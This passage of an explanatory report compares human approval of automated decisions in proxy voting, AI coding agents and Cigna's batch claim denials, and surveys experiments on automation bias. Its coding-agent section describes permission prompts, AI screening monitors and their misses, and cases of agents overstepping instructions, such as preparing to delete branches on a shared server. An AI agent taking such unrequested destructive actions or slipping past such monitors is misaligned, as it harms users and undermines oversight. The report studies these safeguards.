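Moving the recommendations in-house does change the approver's incentives. A manager that follows ISS can point to ISS when a vote looks foolish, whereas JPMorgan would have to defend its own system. Atkins said in December 2026 that managers remain responsible for their votes even when they use proxy advisers, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). That responsibility is easier to feel when there is no outside adviser to blame. But it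 falls on the firm, and the employee who has eight minutes for a proposal may not feel it much more than before, and still has the same time and the same paperwork for an exception.

Outsiders also lose a way to check how managers decide their votes. A company can reply to a proxy adviser's report, but it won't normally see the analysis of it from a manager's private software. Researchers would have no recommendations to compare with the votes. If a manager accepted every answer from its own AI, its public voting record would show no suspicious agreement with anyone, so the manager might look like one of the most independent voters in the market.

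Published reasons for votes won't show whether a person checked them, since software can write those too. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (2026) also reports that BlackRock has removed from its policy a statement that it would typically tell companies why it supported a shareholder proposal. Hardy suggests that clients ask managers which votes they automate, which a person always reviews and what triggers a review of an unusual proposal. Clients should also ask how often reviewers changed the system's answer and how long they spent on it. An in-house platform could easily record both, so a manager that builds one has less excuse than ISS's customers had for not knowing whether its staff are checking.

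## Human approval in AI coding tools and insurance denials

Override rates are hard to find for shareholder votes, but the companies that make AI coding agents have begun to publish similar figures. A coding agent is a program that carries out plain-language requests by writing code and running commands on the user's computer. Some commands can destroy work or leak data, so the makers added a step in which a person must give approval. Health insurers have a much older approval step, in which a doctor signs before the company refuses a claim on medical grounds. Leaked records from the American insurer Cigna indicate how long its doctors took to sign.

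### What a permission prompt asks

A permission prompt shows the user an action that a coding agent is about to take and waits for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work within a project. The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server and prepares a command to delete every one that matches a pattern. The developer can approve the command, refuse it, or approve it and turn off the prompt for similar commands. The developer may have meant only the branches on their own machine, and would have to notice that the command would delete branches on the server to catch the mistake.

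An AI coding tool that asks for approval stops work if nobody answers, whereas an auto-submitted ballot goes through. That default ought to be safer, but the quickest way for a developer to keep the work going is to click "approve".

That article reports that users accepted 93 percent of prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. Anthropic thinks a rate that high means many people are clicking by reflex. It may well be right, but the rate alone can't show it. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 proposed commands are dangerous. Someone who rejects only those five has an approval rate of 99.5 percent, which is higher than the real one. Someone with a 97 percent approval rate could refuse 30 commands that were merely unhelpful and approve all five dangerous ones.

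OpenAI uses an AI reviewer that approves even more often, though it can't get bored. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this reviewer, a second agent that checks the riskier actions of Codex, the company's coding agent. It approves about 99 percent of them, but in tests with made-up cases where the coding agent had overstepped its instructions, it refused 90 percent.

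The trend in Claude Code refusals is a little more worrying than the refusal rate itself. Users can exempt routine commands from approval prompts, so they should, if anything, refuse a larger share of the prompts that remain. Instead, the share they refused fell from 7 percent to 3 percent. This is weak evidence, since the agents may have improved, the users changed, and many exemptions cover risky commands as well as routine ones.

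Claude Code users do push back on other questions, rejecting 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes in ordinary language what the user asked for, and it comes before the user has waited for anything. Some of these users probably only wanted a change to the plan. Still, the rejections make it hard to argue that developers accept whatever the agent proposes.

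### One dangerous command

Anthropic got a better measure by planting a bad proposal. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Approval prompts exist to catch clearly dangerous commands, so for most of these testers approval had stopped being a real review. Their review was already poor before they had time to tire.

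How far this applies to developers at work is less certain. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where deleting a file would have done them no harm. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful or led them to assume that the setup was safe. The decline over a session could partly reflect differences between testers who saw many prompts and those who saw few. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change. But even if developers at work caught such commands three times as often, they would still miss more than half of them.

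### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code users tend to approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops.) People who approve every command can object to each one and seldom need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run can object only by interrupting. More interruptions are therefore what one would expect if experienced users were still watching the agent and had not given up on oversight.

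Watching a coding tool work can be a better way to supervise it than approving each command. A single command is often hard to judge without knowing where the work is heading, and a person who has read forty harmless commands has less attention left for the next. Software is also unusually easy to check afterwards, because the user can run it to see whether it works. Anthropic says the shift from approving to watching may be slower in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

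The interruptions are only partly evidence of scrutiny, though. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply technical context it lacked (32 percent). They also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent), or because they had already got enough help (7 percent). Nobody measured whether people who reach 750 sessions interrupt in time. These people are also enthusiasts, who may have worked this way from the start and may set harder tasks that need more steering.

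Long runs are the hardest to supervise. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough for anyone to watch, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1 percent of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Human involvement also seems to decline as tasks get more complex. In other software built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic considers both figures upper bounds.

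The agent does some of the flagging itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions help when the agent is unsure, but not when it is confident and wrong, as with the branches on the shared server.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) reach a similar view from outside the industry. They argue that AI agents need more than a person in the approval chain, and they describe three practices: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens and steering it. All three require knowing what the system can and can't do, which a user who only clicks on prompts has little chance to learn.

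### Standing permissions and automated screening

Many developers have removed the approval prompts without replacing them. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that exempts certain shell commands from approval. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent allowed any command that starts with the name of a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, because the agent can write a Python program that does the same thing as a forbidden command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

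OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. A sizable minority had exempted every command beginning with "python", and one settings file always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself without restrictions. Trębacz and colleagues blame the prompts, which interrupt people so often over trivial matters that people remove the check entirely. A rule that allows all Python commands takes one line and approves even programs that nobody has written yet. A custom voting policy also settles decisions in advance, but its author has to think about how to vote on different matters.

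Both companies now offer a second AI model as the approver. In Claude Code's version, called auto mode, the agent can read files and edit code inside the project without review. Everything else goes to a fast filter that leans towards blocking, and whatever it flags gets a slower second check. The screening model receives the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's own explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad approval. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval.

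In Anthropic's first tests, the screening blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions by its own employees' agents. It missed about nine (17 percent) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to clean up some proposed changes as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to the screening was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

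By August, it had concluded that few people approve carefully. Given the same planted commands as the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent. These included 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that auto mode had let through. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, raising the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of the sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task, and a model graded the sessions.

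Automated screening leaves the person fewer requests to review. OpenAI illustrates this with 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Someone who gets three questions instead of 720 has time to read them, and knows that each action has already failed one check. Neither company has reported whether people do read them more carefully.

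Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's paid plans on 14 August 2026, though not at first for large organisations. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when the work involves high-stakes changes to live systems. Users therefore have to recognise such work in advance, without a prompt to remind them.

### Denials signed in batches

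In March 2023 ProPublica, an American news organisation, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with The Capitol Forum into a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the medical conditions for which it will cover each test or treatment. Software compares the codes on a claim with the list and flags mismatches. A medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, then signs the denials.

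According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that speed but about five years of full-time work at five minutes a claim. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said 50 claims took ten seconds.

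One of those claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. A blood test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D, but Cigna refused to pay $350 for the test, saying it was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, even though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer read the file and overturned the denial. The medical record contained the grounds for paying the claim, but according to former employees, the first doctor would not have seen any patient's record.

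PxDx was profitable for Cigna only if the doctor's part cost almost nothing. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. An ordinary review of each claim would have cost more than that. Before PxDx, Cigna had paid many small claims because checking them wasn't worthwhile.

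Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, defends it by saying that it stopped payment for unneeded or even harmful care, that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors, and that everyone gains when health care costs less. Muney also said that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims, which is strong evidence coming from a supporter of the system. The cost argument has some merit, but if the list is good enough to decide alone, the doctor's signature only adds the appearance of a medical judgement.

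### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it built the system to pay for routine screenings faster, and that denials didn't deprive anyone of care because they came after treatment. Cigna also said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, in a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

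Cigna gives its fullest defence in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). There, Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It says they could work fast because the policies already reflected the medical research. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

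If Cigna is right about what its doctors looked at, they were repeating the comparison that the software had just made, with the same codes and the same policy. A doctor doing this could catch a matching error but could not recognize a patient whose circumstances made the usual rule wrong. Cigna says its doctors would overturn a denial on appeal if they saw evidence that the test was necessary, which suggests the evidence would have mattered in the first review too.

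Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. On 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for benefits. According to Cigna's summary of the ruling, the patients could not point to anything in their health plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. But Courthouse News reported that the judge let some of them argue that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members, and competed unfairly under California law, because its own terms called for a doctor to evaluate the need for care. The outcome can therefore depend on whether anyone reviewed the denials, even if many of them were correct.

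No court has yet decided that. One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case on 12 August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Only one of the two still in the case has the unfair competition claim. Later that month, the two sides asked the court to extend several deadlines by about two weeks. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) would make the patients' brief for a class action due on 29 October 2026 and their final reply due on 15 March 2027. The trial date is 30 November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses are giving joint testimony for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. That evidence might show how long the doctors took and how often they refused to sign, a figure missing from the public accounts.

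### What the law asks of a reviewer

Many states already expected an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company denied it on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica in 2023 that a doctor who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with the state's law. Newer state laws specify in more detail what the doctor must do.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make the decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent medical judgement and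 not relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. Texas restricts software further, forbidding insurers' reviewers to let an automated system make any part of an adverse decision.

These rules would weaken Cigna's defence if the same facts arose today, since codes and a coverage policy don't contain the patient's history. They would be much less effective against a doctor who has the record on the screen and signs without reading it. Neither California's law nor Arizona's sets a minimum time per case. State insurance law also generally doesn't apply to health plans that large employers fund themselves.

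Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not ensure that overseers have the time or a reason to use their power to reject the system's output.

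The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses might not cover AI coding tools or insurance denials. The Act's list of these uses includes pricing and risk assessment for health insurance, but it doesn't explicitly include a private insurer's handling of claims, and general coding tools aren't on it. Software that only carries out rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act, which could exclude a list like Cigna's. The rules for the listed uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

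### Who pays for a wrong approval

| | Coding agent's permission prompt | Cigna's batched denials |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Dozens or hundreds a day for a developer | About 60,000 in a month for one doctor |
| Cost of refusing | The task stalls, or the agent tries another way | Someone has to handle the claim individually |
| Cost of a wrong approval | Lost work, leaked data or damage to live systems, mostly for the developer or employer | A bill of typically a few hundred dollars, for the patient |
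| Who learns of it | The developer, often quickly, unless data leaked unnoticed | The patient, who seldom appeals |

Developers have much better incentives to review carefully than Cigna's doctors did. They can refuse with one keystroke, and they or their employers suffer if they approve the wrong thing. They still exempt whole programming languages from review, probably in part because each refusal takes a little time and any one approval is unlikely to cause a disaster. The testers who missed the planted commands wouldn't have suffered from a wrong approval, so they were more like Cigna's doctors, who didn't pay the patients' bills and received a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

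Cigna's doctors also had little chance to learn from mistakes. The company estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. If, hypothetically, 30,000 of the 300,000 denials were wrong and those patients appealed at the expected rate, appeals would reveal 1,500 of the errors and leave 28,500 undetected. Patients with a good case may appeal more often than others, but the bills were small enough that many people would grumble and pay, as a former Cigna executive put it.

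Appeals are also slow. Van Terheyden's denial arrived early in 2022, and the outside reviewer overturned it in late June. In that time, the doctor who signed the denial could have denied another 200,000 claims at the pace shown on the scorecard.

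## Experiments on making people check AI advice

Cigna's records show how fast its doctors signed denials, but not how many of those denials were wrong, because nobody has checked every claim. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting the mistakes themselves, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. Medical researchers have done the same with diagnoses, giving doctors cases with known answers and counting how many wrong recommendations they accept.

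The most informative design gives one group right advice, another wrong advice and a third none. If people given wrong advice do as well as people given none, they are checking it. If they do worse, the advice has replaced judgement they would otherwise have used.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. An override rate mixes the two. Take 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and assume that overriding a wrong one always leads to the right decision:

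| | Accepts everything | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 0 of 90 | 1 of 90 | 14 of 90 |
| Override rate | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 93 | 82 |

Reviewer B overrides four times as often as A and catches more of the errors, but if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, B makes worse decisions than someone who never checks the recommendations. B does better than A only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 6.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which could easily be true of a command that deletes a company's data. In most settings, though, a remedy that only makes people more suspicious may do no good, so an experiment has to count both kinds of mistake.

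### Doctors given faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in mid-2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the output critically. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations, and could also use their ordinary reference sources. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

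Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9 percent and those with faulty advice 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment (plus or minus about 6). The doctor's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the sound-advice group and 76.1 percent in the faulty-advice group. Only half the cases contained an error, so if those cases account for the whole difference, diagnostic accuracy in them was about 29 points lower. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

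The trial included no untrained doctors, so it shows that the course didn't solve the problem, but not whether it helped. It also had no group without advice, so part of the gap could come from the group given faulty advice missing good advice in three cases, rather than from bad advice misleading them. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without advice, and wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline.

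Errors that researchers plant may be easier or harder to spot than errors a system makes by itself. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used the system's own errors. They asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a research system that cites medical sources, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

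In 48 cases the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong, and the doctors gave up the right answer in 17 of them (35 percent). In 171 cases the doctor was initially wrong and CORA was right, and the doctors kept the wrong answer in 61 of them (36 percent). The doctors weren't accepting everything CORA recommended, and they relied on it too much and too little at almost the same rate.

Other studies report much lower rates, partly because their denominators include cases where the AI was right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and wrong advice overturned 38 correct judgements out of 560 assessments made with AI, or about 7 percent. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), wrong AI answers led pathologists into error in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2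 percent. But the AI was wrong only 120 times, so the rate among those cases was 10 percent.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists saw ten correct suggestions presented as AI advice, meant to build their trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. On the wrong ones, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. The AI was simulated and made far more errors than a product on sale should, so the size of the fall may not carry over to clinics.

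### Judging before seeing the advice

Several remedies are "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt quick acceptance and make the person think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the idea on AI advice in 2021 with 199 people. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the forcing functions they tested reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, while explanations had not reduced it. The newer experiments on such steps each lasted a single session, so they can't show whether an effect lasts through weeks of routine use.

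One way to make people think is to have them answer before they see the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see a customised GPT-4's opinion either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who answered first scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups beat the 75 percent that doctors scored with conventional resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by about 9 points.

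This result counts against judging first as a way to benefit most from good advice. It is weaker evidence about whether judging first protects against bad advice. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as high as the doctors did with it, so a doctor who defers to such a system will usually gain.

The dermatology study is more discouraging. All its doctors committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, but when CORA was wrong, they still abandoned a third of their correct answers. They might have abandoned more if they had seen CORA's answer at the start, but nobody tested that.

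When reviewers judge first and their answer goes into the same system, the AI may also lean towards that answer, which makes its agreement less useful as a check. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view, but saw signs in the transcripts that it didn't. An easy fix is to have the AI finish its analysis before it receives anything from the doctor.

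Cases took a little longer when the doctor went first, averaging 688 seconds compared with 631 when the AI went first, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six participants who hadn't followed the procedure.

### Delays, questions and written reasons

The simplest forcing function is a delay before the "approve" button becomes active, which adds the length of the delay to every item. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a rare target in a cluttered picture. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, summarise earlier results in which a delay stopped people from hitting the wrong key out of habit in easy searches. People can also wait out a delay without looking, and in hard searches, making them take longer did not reduce misses.

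Asking for written reasons uses the time better. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment run during a university data science class. Students drafted a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that recommended a made-up theory with fictitious references. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and 64 also had to write a brief reason each time.

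Students who gave reasons accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 percent among those who only clicked. Acceptance of the sound suggestions didn't fall (81 percent without reasons and 86 percent with them, a difference that could be chance). Overall, the share of right decisions rose from 58 to about 73 percent. This is what a remedy should do, since the students got better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones and didn't simply reject more of both.

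The reasons students gave were often thin. They defended flawed suggestions with phrases such as "stronger evidence" and "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed one with the same "Not really necessary". So the requirement to give reasons may have worked partly by slowing people down, or by making each suggestion feel like a separate decision. Professional reviewers could soon come to rely on stock phrases, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text.

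Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions rose from about two minutes to five, or about 22 seconds more per suggestion. For the hypothetical team with 20,000 ballot items, an extra 22 seconds per item would add 122 hours to a 1,680-hour season. That would be a reasonable addition if reviewers kept giving honest reasons.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, a study of 214 people recruited online. An AI produced a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks, and three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group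 just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions over-relied on the AI the least, and people who answered the what-if question over-relied the most. The difference between these groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no question. One adjusted analysis linked the assumptions question to less accurate feedback than no question. The paper's conclusion that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" therefore warrants caution. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, so user preference is a poor basis for choosing a safeguard.

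The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why only one worked. A plausible reason is that the students had to defend every suggestion, including the flawed ones, while participants in the online study could answer a question about a sound step and never think about the faulty one. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another experiment, with 373 people, in which three forcing interventions did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

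### Explanations and signs of confidence

Explanations have a poor record of helping reviewers catch bad AI advice, even though knowing why the AI recommends something should make a bad reason easier to spot. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

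The most useful finding is that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. *AI Watchdog* draws this from five experiments with 731 people. An explanation such as "This director sits on six boards" meets that condition because a reviewer can look up the number in a minute. Checking "This pay plan is poorly aligned with performance" takes longer because the reviewer would have to redo the analysis.

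A displayed confidence score is meant to help reviewers decide where to focus their effort. The citations in Chanda and colleagues' study worked much like a confidence score, though the study didn't test one. For each of 192 questions, three doctors rated whether each source supported CORA's answer. A majority found at least one supporting source for 80 percent of the questions, and CORA was right on 93 percent of those, compared with 66 percent of the rest.

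Those percentages imply about 24 wrong answers, 13 of them among the 38 questions without support. A reviewer who studied only those 38 would cover a fifth of the questions and could catch more than half the errors. The other 11 errors would be among the 154 answers that looked safe.

The doctors' behaviour shows how dangerous a wrong answer is when a source seems to support it. When CORA was wrong and the doctors saw no supporting source, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source supported the wrong answer, they did so in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the doctors weren't randomly assigned to see good or bad sources, so someone who already doubted CORA may have judged its sources more harshly. A confidence score would probably have the same weakness, because it saves time by letting people check some answers less carefully, and those would include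 confident mistakes. Reading citations also takes longer than reading a score.

### A second opinion

Second readers help only if their mistakes differ from the first reader's. Chen and Howe cite earlier work on visual search in which, if one searcher missed a rare target, the other usually did too, though Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, call the evidence mixed. The breast screening service in the Australian state of Victoria has two radiologists read every mammogram and calls in a third if they disagree. This takes at least twice the reading time of a single radiologist.

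An AI can give a second opinion more cheaply than a person can, and may make different mistakes. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI wrote a summary of where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with comments on both views. Among doctors who had answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. This is good evidence for having an AI disagree with a person, but weaker evidence for having a person choose between two AIs. An asset manager whose custom policy and benchmark recommendation conflict is closer to the second situation. Someone in that position can't accept both recommendations, but can still pick one without reading anything.

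### Accountability, pay and workload

There is little recent evidence on whether paying people for accuracy makes them check AI advice more carefully. Ghosh and colleagues told all their participants that high-quality feedback could earn a bonus, so they had no comparison group that wasn't offered one. Some participants still accepted flawed plans.

In an experiment cited by Becker and colleagues, video recording people as they searched improved their overall detection but did not reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. Recording adds no time to the review itself, but someone has to watch the recordings if reviewers are to keep believing they might be checked.

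Accountability and pay are both hard to use as incentives because nobody knows which approvals were wrong. Ordinary feedback reveals mistaken refusals more often than mistaken approvals. *You shall not pass*, a study of how people check identity cards, points out that a shop assistant who refuses a genuine card soon learns of the mistake because the customer produces other proof, while an assistant who accepts a fake will probably never hear about it. Rewarding reviewers based on this feedback would teach them to approve more.

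The experiments suggest that giving each reviewer fewer items isn't enough. It is also the most expensive remedy, since halving the load doubles the staff. The doctors in Pakistan had twelve and a half minutes a case, far more than most approvers get, and faulty advice still misled them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the share of overturned judgements was about 7 percent with or without time pressure, though the resulting errors were larger under pressure.

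Long sessions don't always make people worse at checking. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that readers of mammograms mostly improved as they went on, unlike the radar operators in classic studies of vigilance. The researchers suggest this was because the readers could take as long as they needed over each image and cared about finding disease. Anthropic's testers, who caught fewer planted commands late in a session, had less reason to care. People who have only seconds probably need more time to do a real review, but extra time does little for someone who isn't looking for errors.

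### Why rare errors slip past

People miss more errors when errors are rare. Chen and Howe cite a laboratory version of baggage screening in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent quadrupled the miss rate. When targets appear in a tenth of the pictures or fewer, untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

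Someone who has seen hundreds of harmless bags expects the next one to be harmless too, so they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they call something a threat. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* confirms the shorter search with eye tracking, reporting that people look at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare. Neither habit is foolish, because if one bag in a thousand holds a threat, a screener who clears everything is right 99.9 percent of the time.

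The same thing may well happen to people who approve AI recommendations, though reading a plan is different from scanning a picture. If it does, reviewers get worse at catching the remaining errors as the AI improves, and experiments with errors in half the cases, like the one in Pakistan, could overstate how many errors people would catch at work.

### Fake threats in the baggage queue

Because real threats are rare, many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The system then tells the screener whether the threat was fake, and records the share of fake threats each screener catches. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose share falls too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection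 for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

This solves the problem of feedback, because the airport knows the right answer for every fake. At the European airport studied, screeners caught 88 percent of the fakes. That figure may overstate their skill, because a screener can score well by learning what a fake looks like. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the fakes, they judged that 34 percent contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65 percent of the fakes projected onto loose items in a tray, but in only 8 percent of those projected into bags.

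Fakes may also help people catch real threats. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among similar-looking Ls, with a T in 10 percent of the pictures. The researchers then added 50 pictures that always contained a T to a run of 250, and gave feedback after each added picture. Students found more of the ordinary targets, with no rise in false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, 32 students found 75.6 percent of the ordinary targets when the researchers added such pictures and 68.0 percent when they didn't.

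When all the seeded pictures contained one kind of target, the benefit didn't extend to finding the other kind. Eye tracking showed that this was because the students looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had been seeing often, and didn't inspect more of each picture. A further experiment suggested that the gain came from making targets seem common, not from the feedback.

Chen and Howe had hoped to recommend seeding for breast screening but ended up advising against a trial. They compared two readers per image with one reader who also saw enough extra images containing a fake tumour to make the workload equal. In their more realistic experiment, seeding raised both the share of tumours found and the number of false alarms. Readers were more willing to report a tumour but apparently no better at telling one from harmless tissue, much like Reviewer B in the table.

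The difference may be partly due to how much each team raised the share of pictures with a target. Chen and Howe's extra images raised it from 4 to 44 percent, while the 50 extra pictures in Becker and colleagues' first experiment raised it from 10 to 25 percent. Both teams tested volunteers on simple shapes, and Chen and Howe had only 14 initial readers. The extra time required also varied. Adding 50 pictures to 250 makes the queue a fifth longer. In Chen and Howe's letter-search experiment, readers also spent 23 seconds on a picture before deciding it was clear, up from 13.5.

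Airports have used fake threats for years, so it is evidently practical to keep using them in routine screening. But the laboratory experiments can't show whether the gain in detection lasts, and the airport study measured how realistic the fakes were, not whether screeners caught more real weapons.

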